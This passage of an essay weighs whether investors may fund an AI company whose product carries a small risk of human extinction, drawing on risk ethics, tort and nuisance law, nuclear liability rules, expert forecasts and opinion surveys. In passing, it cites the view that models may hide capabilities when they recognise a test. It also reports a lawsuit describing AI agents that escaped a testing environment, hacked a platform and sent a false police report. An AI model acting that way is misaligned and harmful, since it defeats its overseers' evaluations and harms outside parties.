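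A risk can become more catastrophic without becoming more dangerous to any one person. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example with two people, one of whom has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and the other a 1 in 4 chance. If the two risks are independent, the probability that both people die is 1 in 8. If the second person dies only when the first does, it is 1 in 4, and if they never die together, it is zero. The average number of deaths is three quarters in every case. A risk of extinction is the extreme case, because everyone dies if anyone does.

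Tradable pollution permits show why a fixed total can be a poor safeguard. Carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere, and a tonne of it warms the planet equally wherever it came from, so nobody loses if one factory buys another's permit. But some poisons settle around the chimney. If a hundred factories may each release a kilogram of such a poison and one of them buys and uses all the permits, the national total stays the same, while the town next to that factory gets a hundred times its former dose. Regulators who allow such trades therefore need local limits as well.

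The company's risk, like carbon dioxide, falls equally on people everywhere. But the trade concentrates in a single event harm that would have been spread over millions of separate accidents. A limit on total expected deaths does not prevent this, just as a national limit on the poison does not protect the town. Regulators can also measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures the chance of extinction.

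### Whether it is worse to die together

*Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney 1980) shows that a preference for spreading risk equally conflicts with aversion to catastrophe. This well-known result seems to favour the company, because it challenges what may seem obvious, that a risk of killing everyone is worse than scattered risks with the same average number of deaths.

Two people are enough to see why. In one arrangement, the first person is certain to die and the second is safe. In a fairer one, each has an independent 1 in 2 chance of dying, so there is a 1 in 4 chance that nobody dies, a 1 in 2 chance that one person does and a 1 in 4 chance that both do. Both arrangements average one death. Let *u*(*n*) be the value that somebody puts on an outcome with *n* deaths. If she prefers the fairer arrangement and judges only by the number of deaths, then

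¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1),

which simplifies to *u*(0) + *u*(2) > 2*u*(1). So she would rather toss a coin to decide whether both people die or neither does than have exactly one death for certain. She began by wanting equal risks and has ended up preferring a common fate.

The company could use this, since no risk is shared more equally than a risk of extinction. However, the argument depends on judging only by the number of deaths. Someone who wants equal risks could also toss a coin to decide which of the two people dies, which would give each the same chance and cause exactly one death. Keeney's result also assumes that people's risks are independent, and Bernard and colleagues show that without this assumption a fairer distribution can be less catastrophic. If eight billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, their risks are also equal, and about 8,000 of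 them die. Equality therefore gives the company no reason to put everybody in the same danger at the same moment.

Another reason to prefer a common fate is that it leaves no one to grieve. Rheinberger and Treich take an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a defect that nobody can identify. If they take one plane each, exactly one of them will die. If they all take the same plane, there is a 3 in 4 chance that everybody lives and a 1 in 4 chance that everybody dies. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying either way, and Schelling thinks they should fly together.

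He is surely right about the family. But they choose for themselves, because of what they mean to one another, and if they die, other families survive. The company would be choosing for strangers, most of whom would not want the rest of humanity to die with them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends the opposite view by comparing three dangers, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths. The first will certainly kill 200 people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the third first, because losing two thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

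Most people who answer surveys do not seem to be catastrophe-averse, at least for smaller numbers of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich list nineteen results from studies of choices about lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

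*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), one of the exceptions, directly tested Keeney's reasoning. Hammerton and colleagues asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of a hundred to die for certain or for each of the hundred to face an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. But when other researchers repeated the test, 42 out of 53 chose the independent risks.

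These surveys are weak evidence about extinction. Most of them concern fewer than a thousand deaths, and people's answers change with the wording. Some people in one of Rheinberger's studies said they would hold the authorities responsible for a series of small accidents but would put a rare large one down to chance. It would be strange to reason that way about a company that released a product after warning investors it might kill everyone.

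Still, they are a reason not to base the case against the company on a dislike of concentrated deaths as such. Extinction differs because it would cause losses beyond the eight billion deaths, and a sum that counts each death once, at the same value, leaves these out. After 1,636 deaths on the roads, other people bring up the victims' children and finish their work, but if a product killed everyone, there would be no children to bring up and nobody to finish the work, read a book or teach a language.

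### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators have had to decide how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. Rheinberger and Treich describe the usual method, which is to draw a line on a graph showing how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen. On a neutral line, an accident that kills 100 people must be ten times rarer than one that kills 10. A catastrophe-averse regulator draws a steeper line, and the larger accident might then have to be a hundred times rarer.

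In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), extended its rules on tolerable risk beyond the nuclear industry. It considers a site intolerably dangerous if 50 or more people are likely to be killed in a single accident there more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded that level. It also expects site operators to keep reducing a risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, it tells inspectors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge this.

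HSE did not design its criterion for extinction, but the company's risk would fail it even if killing eight billion people counted as no worse than killing 50. The limit would then be 1 in 5,000 a year, and a 1% risk in one year is fifty times that. If the limit instead falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as on a neutral line through HSE's figure, it is about 1 in 800 billion a year for eight billion deaths. Even the 1 in 4.9 million figure for ten million investors' driving is about 160,000 times that limit.

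The gap is so wide because HSE sets the same limit for a site however many people own it, while the transfer version would allow a chemical works with a million shareholders to be a million times as dangerous as one with a single owner.

Rheinberger and Treich complain that limits like these have little theory behind them, which is a fair criticism of any particular number. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a clearer basis, but it is catastrophe-neutral because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per death. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner tried to account for the horror of extinction by using an unusually high value of $28 million per life, which put the loss from the extinction of 12 billion people in 2100 at $336 quadrillion. A 1% chance of extinction would then be an expected loss of more than $3 quadrillion.

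### How likely a catastrophe is

All these sums depend on a probability that nobody has measured. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of expert opinion, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI and divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

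On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, they put it at 21.5%. With practical and affordable precautions, that estimate falls to 12%, and none of the 24 risks falls below 5%.

However, "catastrophic" here covers outcomes much milder than extinction. A million deaths would qualify, and so would a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths. The 21.5% therefore can't be treated as the chance of killing eight billion people. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million people, 21.5% would mean 215,000 expected deaths, and each of ten million investors would have to give up 131 years of driving to offset them. The 24 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster might count under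 several of the risks.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The study's margin for the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, which could be wrong even if it was measured precisely.

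Forecasters in tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people. Even the lowest figure comes to 80,000 expected deaths, as many as would be expected if ten million investors each drove for 49 years. These forecasts may be out of date, since the main tournament's results came out in 2023, before most of the progress that worries people now.

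The people who build frontier AI have given some of the highest estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. It also reports a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, so they had reason to choose alarming quotations. Amodei's phrase also covers disasters that many people would survive. His estimate is for AI in general, whereas an investor needs a figure for one company's product.

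Expected deaths depend on the average of these widely differing estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, so the company can't simply choose a low one. A pessimistic estimate can dominate that average even if it is probably wrong. Suppose an investor is 99% sure that the product is perfectly safe, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 1 in 10,000, which is about 490 times the total allowance if each of ten million investors contributes a year's worth of driving risk. To stay within that allowance, she would have to believe that the odds against the pessimistic estimate being right were at least 49,000 to 1.

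It is hard to see what could make anyone confident that the risk is as low as 1 in 4.9 million. Häggström argues that developers' safety tests can't, because no finite number of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. He compares the release of new models with the first nuclear test in 1945. Three physicists had looked into whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead anyway. They were right, and they had a physical theory of the reaction they feared, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory from which to calculate the risk.

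## How the law treats dangers financed or caused by many

Courts and legislatures often have to address a danger before anyone can measure it. They have addressed harm that many people cause together, dangerous businesses with distant owners, and power stations that might poison a whole region. If people generally accepted that small permissions add up to large ones, some judge would probably have excused a defendant on that ground.

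The law is imperfect evidence about morality. A court may refuse damages because it cannot trace the harm, or award them to make other companies more careful, and neither decision shows whether the defendant did wrong. Industries also lobby for rules that suit them. But judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and the losing side has a strong incentive to find flaws in those reasons.

### A hundred wheelbarrows

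In *Thorpe v. Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about a blocked right of way, Lord Justice James considered a defence much like the retired teacher's. He reasoned that one wheelbarrow left on a path may cause no appreciable inconvenience, but if a hundred people each leave one, anybody entitled to use the path may have the obstruction stopped, and it is no defence for any of the hundred to say that his own wheelbarrow did no damage.

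James did not need a theory of what each owner had done wrong. His rule also deals with Nozick's worry that banning every act in a harmful combination is too strict, because some of the acts could safely continue. The person who wants to use the path can sue any of the owners without having to choose which wheelbarrows should go. If ten would leave her room to pass, the owners can decide among themselves which ten stay.

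In *Lambton v. Mellish* (1894), two rival showmen each played a noisy organ near the same house, and the judge held each responsible for the combined noise because each knew what the other was doing. Even if the teacher has never met the other shareholders, she also knows what they are doing, because she knows from the prospectus how many shares the company is selling and what it plans to build.

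American courts have reached similar results about pollution. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 defendants fouled a creek, each by an amount too small to matter on its own, and the court let the landowner downstream sue to stop them all. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, provides that other people's contributions to a nuisance do not excuse the defendant's own. If a court can divide the damage, a polluter may have to pay for only his part, but he is not excused because that part is small.

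These cases are strong evidence against inferring that what many people do together is permissible because each person's part is small. They are weaker evidence that the teacher's purchase is wrong, because the defendants left their own barrows on the path or poured their own waste into the creek, whereas she gave money to a company that does the dangerous work. Also, the path was already blocked when the case came to court, while her company has probably not hurt anyone.

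### Activities that everyone takes part in

The law sometimes treats a danger more leniently because many people create it. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even when reasonable care was taken, on anyone who engages in an "abnormally dangerous" activity. As Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Driving is exempt because it is common, so a pedestrian hit by a car normally has to prove that the driver was careless.

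The official commentary explains the exemption by reciprocity, much as Fletcher did. According to the commentary, the risks of a widespread activity such as driving "are imposed by the many on each other" (quoted in Simons 2009, *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*).

This exemption is probably the closest the law comes to the argument for pooling, but it does little to help investors. It depends on how many people carry on an activity, not on how many finance it. Ten million shareholders would be only about 3% of the American population, and owning shares in a company that blasts rock does not count as carrying on blasting. The exemption also does not authorise the activity. A company that qualifies for it still has to pay for harm it causes carelessly, and a court may still decide that the company should not have gone ahead.

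The commentary's second reason for the exemption is that a common activity usually benefits people widely. Strict liability seems fairer when a few people enjoy the benefits and others bear the risk. Simons finds the same idea in section 24, under which people who approach a danger to benefit from it cannot claim strict liability. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and mauls a neighbour, the zoo must pay her even if it took every reasonable precaution. A visitor mauled by the tiger has to prove negligence, because he came to see the animals.

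On this reasoning, someone who uses an AI model and comes to harm through it might have a weaker claim than someone who has never used one. But that depends on how broadly "benefit" is defined. Simons points out that everyone may benefit from blasting, because it makes buildings cheaper, and that if such broad benefits counted, strict liability would cover nothing. An AI company that relied on benefits to the whole economy would be making an argument that could also exempt blasting. The *Restatement (Third)* also dropped an earlier rule that counted an activity's value to the community in its favour.

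Shavell would abolish the exemption of common activities from strict liability. He imagines an activity that endangers everyone nearby and that only one person in a town carries on. Strict liability would give that person a reason to do less of it or find safer methods. If many of his neighbours take it up, each is as dangerous as he was, and the case for strict liability is as strong. Yet the law now holds them liable only if they are careless. Shavell would make drivers strictly liable to the pedestrians and cyclists they hit, though not to other drivers.

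He also doubts that the exemption reflects any settled view about fairness. No other country seems to have such an exemption, and he traces the American one to the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement* in 1938. They were supposed to summarise the law, but he finds that they devised this part themselves, perhaps because it was a convenient way to limit strict liability. If he is right, the rule is weak evidence of what people think they owe one another. The reciprocity argument may still be sound, but it can't rely on the rule for support.

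### Whether building frontier AI is a common activity

Using AI is now about as ordinary as driving, but very few companies can build a frontier model. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for making those companies strictly liable. He writes that training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not activities of common usage" because they take so much computing power. He expects more trouble with the other condition for strict liability, that the risk stays highly significant even when everyone takes reasonable care. He thinks the evidence supports the view that frontier AI meets this condition, but concedes that no court has treated a software project that way and that doing so would be a substantial innovation.

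A company might still try to use the exemption. Shavell notes that an activity can count as common even if only one firm carries it on, provided it is "pervasive within the community". A gas company's work, for example, may be exempt because its pipes run under every street. AI systems have spread into offices, schools and hospitals in much the same way. American courts have also interpreted "common" broadly, at times applying it to operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and setting off fireworks.

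Reciprocity would not explain such a decision, however, because the gas company's customers don't impose a similar risk on the company. The better explanation is that nearly everyone uses gas. An AI company could make a similar argument from the benefits of its products, but that argument would not depend on how many shareholders the company had.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, sees other obstacles to strict liability. American courts have generally refused to apply section 20 to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, reasoning that the danger comes from how buyers use them. Many of the worst risks from AI involve criminals misusing a model that someone else built. Ramakrishnan also expects more companies, in more countries, to develop models with dangerous abilities, which will make it harder to call the work uncommon. Each developer's legal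 position would then improve as the total danger grew, which is Shavell's objection to the exemption.

Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence law, which makes a developer pay only if it acted unreasonably. A developer gets only part of the benefit its model creates, but under strict liability it would pay for all the harm. It might then stop its model from discussing safe doses of a common medicine, even though most people who ask would be better off knowing. For this kind of problem, Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising useful activities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could run a subsidy detailed enough to reward each useful ability of a general-purpose model.

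This objection to strict liability is serious for everyday mistakes but less persuasive for catastrophes, where the sums at stake are so large that a developer has reason to be very cautious even if it captures only a fraction of the benefits. Neither side claims that paying damages, or being excused from paying them, gives a company authority to endanger everyone.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that courts could adopt strict liability for advanced AI on their own, or state legislatures could instruct them to. Legislatures have mostly done less. Ramakrishnan cites California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose how they guard against the misuse of dangerous capabilities. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill proposed strict liability for certain injuries that AI models cause to people who do not use them, but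 it did not pass that year.

The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). A separate EU directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and does not require victims to prove fault, though they still have to show that the product was defective. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

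### Investors who risk only their stake

A driver who carelessly injures someone may have to pay with her savings or her house, and most countries make her carry insurance. A shareholder has *limited liability*, so she can lose only what she paid for her shares. If the company injures people and runs out of money, the victims cannot make her pay the rest. Owning shares therefore carries much less financial responsibility for injuries than driving does.

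Limited liability can make a dangerous business profitable for its owners even when it does society more harm than good. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of killing everyone. Its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so the risk costs them, as owners, an average of $10 billion. If each of eight billion lives counts as $10 million, the average loss to everyone is $800 trillion, which is 80,000 times as much. (The shareholders would die too, which gives them a better reason for caution than their shares do.)

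Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), proposed that shareholders should pay whatever the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. In their example, if a hotel fire caused $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay for, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. Under the stricter rule that applies to business partners, the victims could demand the whole $200 million from her if the other owners had no money.

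Small investors could usually bear the sums they owed. Hansmann and Kraakman think damages would rarely exceed a public company's value by more than five times that value. At that limit, someone with $5,000 of their $100,000 savings in the company would owe $25,000. That would be painful but not much worse than a bad year on the stock market, and investors could insure against it. To stop shareholders from escaping by selling as soon as they heard of a disaster, liability would fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first.

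Under this proposal, the teacher's share of the danger would determine how much of the compensation she owed, but it would not show that her contribution was harmless. If ten million people split the compensation, each would pay less, but the victims would still be owed the full amount.

The main objections to collecting from shareholders in proportion to their holdings are practical. LoPucki writes in *Against Limited Liability* (2026) that it could take thousands of lawsuits, and cites Joseph Grundfest's warning that investors could hold their shares in countries whose courts would not enforce the judgments. LoPucki would instead pursue the people who controlled the company when it did wrong, usually in a single suit. This would hold those who decided to take the risk responsible, and small investors like the teacher would normally owe nothing.

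Schley, who defends limited liability, calls the issue a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. But Hansmann and Kraakman report that the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville set up a $1.7 billion fund for people its products had made ill, and that the fund ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. Victims may also accept low settlements because they know the company could not pay more, so a company can leave people uncompensated without going bankrupt.

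*Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would begin with strict liability for companies whose AI causes harm. If a company could not pay, its victims could pursue the businesses that own it and, as a last resort, individual investors. Strine observes that "neither AI nor limited liability exist in a state of nature". A legislature gave shareholders limited liability and could take it away, so they cannot treat it as a permission they had before they invested.

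None of these rules would work for a large enough disaster. If the company killed a million people and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. Ten million equal shareholders would owe $1 million each, and most would go bankrupt. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that their proposal only moves the limit on liability to the point where shareholders become insolvent. If the company caused human extinction, each shareholder would owe $8 billion, and no one would be alive to collect the damages.

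Weil tries to solve this problem with punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. A company that causes a small accident would also pay for the risk it took of a catastrophe of the same kind. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If it also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same fault, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for the minor accident. On average, the company would then pay the expected cost of the disaster, and it would do so before a disaster left nobody to pay.

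The method works only if there is some warning before a catastrophe and courts can estimate a probability that experts disagree about wildly. It may also discourage companies from looking for faults. Ramakrishnan fears that tort liability in general has this effect, because a developer that investigates a danger may be producing evidence against itself. He concludes that governments urgently need to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs. Even if courts set the punitive damages at exactly the right amount, the money would go to the victims of the small accident, and everyone else would have borne the risk of the large one without compensation or any say in the matter.

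### How nuclear power got permission

Civil nuclear power is probably the best example of a society knowingly accepting a non-reciprocal risk of disaster. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guaranteed the public some compensation and limited the industry's liability.

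The law now provides two layers of compensation. Since 2024, the operator of each large reactor has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. With some 95 reactors taking part, the second layer comes to about $15 billion and the total to about $15.5 billion. Congress has promised to consider what else to do if the damage exceeds that total.

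The members of this pool contribute money, not permissions to endanger people. Each operator may have to pay for an accident at a competitor's plant, so they all have a reason to care about one another's safety. Joining the pool does not exempt a company from the ordinary rules. It still needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however many shareholders it has. People living nearby can request a hearing before the Commission grants the licence, and the Commission's inspectors can shut a reactor down.

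People who lived near two planned power stations challenged the limit on liability in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). They argued that it denied them full compensation and gave them nothing adequate in return. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because it gave victims a guaranteed fund and made claims easier to win. The residents had not agreed to the risk. The Court relied instead on a decision by Congress, which they had some say in electing.

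This may have been unfair to the people living near the reactor. They lived with its dangers while a majority elsewhere in the country got electricity, and a limit on liability is a kind of subsidy from possible victims to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the limit does not reduce the harm an accident could cause. But the arrangement includes protections that pooled permissions lack, such as public debate, inspections, and money for the injured.

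Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar law could encourage AI companies to meet strict safety standards by limiting their liability in return. It might work well for accidents that kill hundreds of people. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, $15.5 billion covers 1,550 deaths, slightly fewer than the number ten million American drivers would be expected to cause in a year. The worst AI risks far exceed that. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

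Foreigners also have a stronger complaint when a single country licenses AI than when it licenses a reactor, because a reactor accident mainly harms people nearby, whereas an American company's AI might kill people anywhere.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

Strict liability and Price-Anderson both deal mainly with payment after an accident. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, went to a California court in San Francisco to try to prevent an accident, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want an order barring the companies from developing their most advanced models further.

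The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits say the companies' practices create a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something everyone is entitled to, such as public health or safety. They cite both possible catastrophes and harm that has already happened. Their complaint describes AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and others that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

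Nuisance law, which governed the cases of the wheelbarrows and the creek, suits a danger with many contributors. If the court accepted that frontier development as a whole was a nuisance, no company could defend itself merely by saying that its own models added little to the total. The number of its shareholders wouldn't matter either, because the nonprofits are suing the companies and seek nothing from the shareholders.

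The plaintiffs will still find it hard to win. Judges are usually much more willing to stop a nuisance that is happening than one that may happen, and the past incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes the suit is meant to prevent. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, so the nonprofits will have to show a loss of their own. The companies may well also argue that a decision to halt a whole industry belongs to legislators. That would be a reasonable objection to letting one judge decide, but in making it the companies would concede that the decision is a public one.

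When Claims Journal reported the suit the next day, Meta had declined to comment and the other companies had not yet replied.

Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. After that request, which was still pending in mid-November, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking among other things to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

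In their complaint, the nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the danger, including Anthropic's warning about insurance. Anthropic published that warning for prospective shareholders, who will find it harder to complain later about a risk they were warned of. The nonprofits cite it as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger to everyone else.

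## How people judge shared risks and divided responsibility

Fletcher's theory implies that people who endanger one another equally owe one another nothing for ordinary accidents. Experiments can test whether most people agree. They cannot show what anyone is permitted to do, since most people may be wrong, but they matter because the argument for pooling starts from what people already accept about driving. A defender may also point out that ten million investors read a warning of catastrophe and bought the shares anyway. Experiments on group decisions help show how much that tells us.

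### Who should pay after an accident

Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, in *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (2014), asked people about who should pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. In one story, Philip Blair is cycling on his day off when a spike hidden under leaves bursts his tyre. He runs into another cyclist, who needs $15,000 of hospital treatment and recovers fully. The usual reasons for strict liability don't apply, because cycling is common, Blair was careful and was not working, and the other cyclist exposed him to the same kind of risk.

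In one study, 198 students and other adults each read two stories about a man named Blair, one in which he rode a bicycle and one in which he drove a pickup truck. Of those who read that Blair was off duty, 61% thought he owed nothing when he was cycling, and 47% thought so when he was driving. On average, they made him pay 20% of the bill as a cyclist and 30% as a driver. People who read that he was driving the truck on company business made him and his company pay 46%. When the researchers repeated the study with 256 adults who each read only one story, the averages were 20% for the cyclist, 38% for the off-duty driver, and 51% for the driver on company business and his company.

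So people are more lenient when the risk is reciprocal, as Fletcher would expect, but 39% still made the off-duty cyclist pay something. Most people who made Blair pay said he had caused the accident and so should compensate the victim, even though he was not careless. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reciprocity, because a truck is more dangerous than a bicycle whoever is in its way. Participants may have cared only about how dangerous Blair's vehicle was, and not about whether his victim endangered him in return.

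Another study, with 84 participants, resembles Fletcher's thought experiment about a reservoir in textile country. In its scenario, a part fails in a small glue factory, a toxic chemical escapes, and a neighbour has a stroke. 88% made the careful owner pay the medical costs when the factory stood among homes, compared with 61% when it stood among similar factories. Some participants suspected the owner of carelessness even though the owner was careful in the story, which probably raised both figures.

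Sanders and colleagues then tested how firmly people hold these views. They gave 235 adults one story each, and asked about half of them to imagine serving on a jury and to read that American courts make people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A new story described a railway whose tank car leaked a toxic chemical because of a defect nobody could have detected.

| Accident | Made the injurer pay something, without instructions | Made the injurer pay something, as jurors |
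|---|---|---|
| Off-duty cyclist hits a cyclist | 46% | 7% |
| Off-duty truck driver hits a cyclist | 58% | 13% |
| Company truck hits a cyclist | 43% | 17% |
| Railway leaks a toxic chemical | 83% | 44% |

Among participants given no instructions, 54% wanted the cyclist to pay nothing, about a third wanted him to pay part of the bill, and a little over a tenth wanted him to pay all of it. Among the jurors, 93% wanted him to pay nothing and nobody wanted him to pay the whole bill. A short explanation of the law changed most people's minds about bicycles and trucks, but it worked less well for the chemical leak. Of the jurors who thought the railway completely innocent, 30% still made it pay.

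This counts against the transfer version, because an investor who gives up her car and buys shares in a dangerous business moves from an activity people judge leniently to one they judge strictly. The evidence that people are stricter with businesses simply for being businesses is less consistent. In the last study, fewer participants made the company that owned the truck pay something than made the off-duty driver pay something, but more made the company pay the whole bill (30% against 19%).

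All these questions were about compensation for an injury to one person. Nobody asked whether Blair should have stayed at home, so we can't infer from the answers which risks people think others may run. Sanders and colleagues also warn that a community that disagrees with the law is not automatically right.

### Risks people choose and risks they dread

The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the dangers people already live with to work out which risks they accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes Starr as a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis who had worked on commercial nuclear power. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those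 that others impose on them.

If Starr was right, we can infer little from an investor's choice about what risks other people would accept. Someone who willingly runs a one-in-a-million risk by buying shares might tolerate only a one-in-a-billion risk if a stranger made the decision for her. However, Starr assumed that people find existing risks acceptable, when they may not know about them or may have no way to reduce them.

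In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues directly asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the activities and technologies were riskier than they should be, which counts against Starr's assumption. Nuclear power stood out as unfamiliar, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. Christine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the study with online participants in 2016 and found a broadly similar pattern.

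These ratings seem to conflict with the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich collected, in which most people did not think deaths were worse when they happened all at once. But nuclear power differs from a familiar danger such as driving in many ways besides the size of its worst accident. People may dread it because they don't understand it or can't control it. Frontier AI shares these features, so people may well judge it more harshly than driving even if the expected number of deaths is the same. They could be wrong to do so, because unfamiliarity can make a safe technology seem dangerous.

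### How much AI risk people would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on an Australian survey of 933 people that asked about the AI risks they would accept, whereas most polls ask only whether people are worried. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Most respondents therefore seem to reject the defence that a dangerous programme is worth running because it brings the benefits sooner.

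The same survey found that 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high, yet only half of the respondents ruled it out, so many people must have asked for airline safety without rejecting a 1% risk. They may not have contradicted themselves, because the question about the 1% risk also included very large benefits. But it would be unwise to treat either answer as a precise limit on the risk people will tolerate, and hypothetical benefits that large may make the company's bargain look better than it is.

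Americans are also divided about what to do. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yet only 48% wanted to pause its development, and 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reports a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

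People may also say they fear extinction without giving it much thought. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This suggests that people's answers to a pollster may be a poor guide to what they would say after thinking about the question for a week. It doesn't show that they accept the risk of extinction, since they might avoid thinking about it because it frightens them or because they feel powerless to prevent it.

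Opinion is clearer on who should make the rules, and few people seem willing to leave this to a company and its shareholders. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Australian survey, only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

### Groups in which nobody feels decisive

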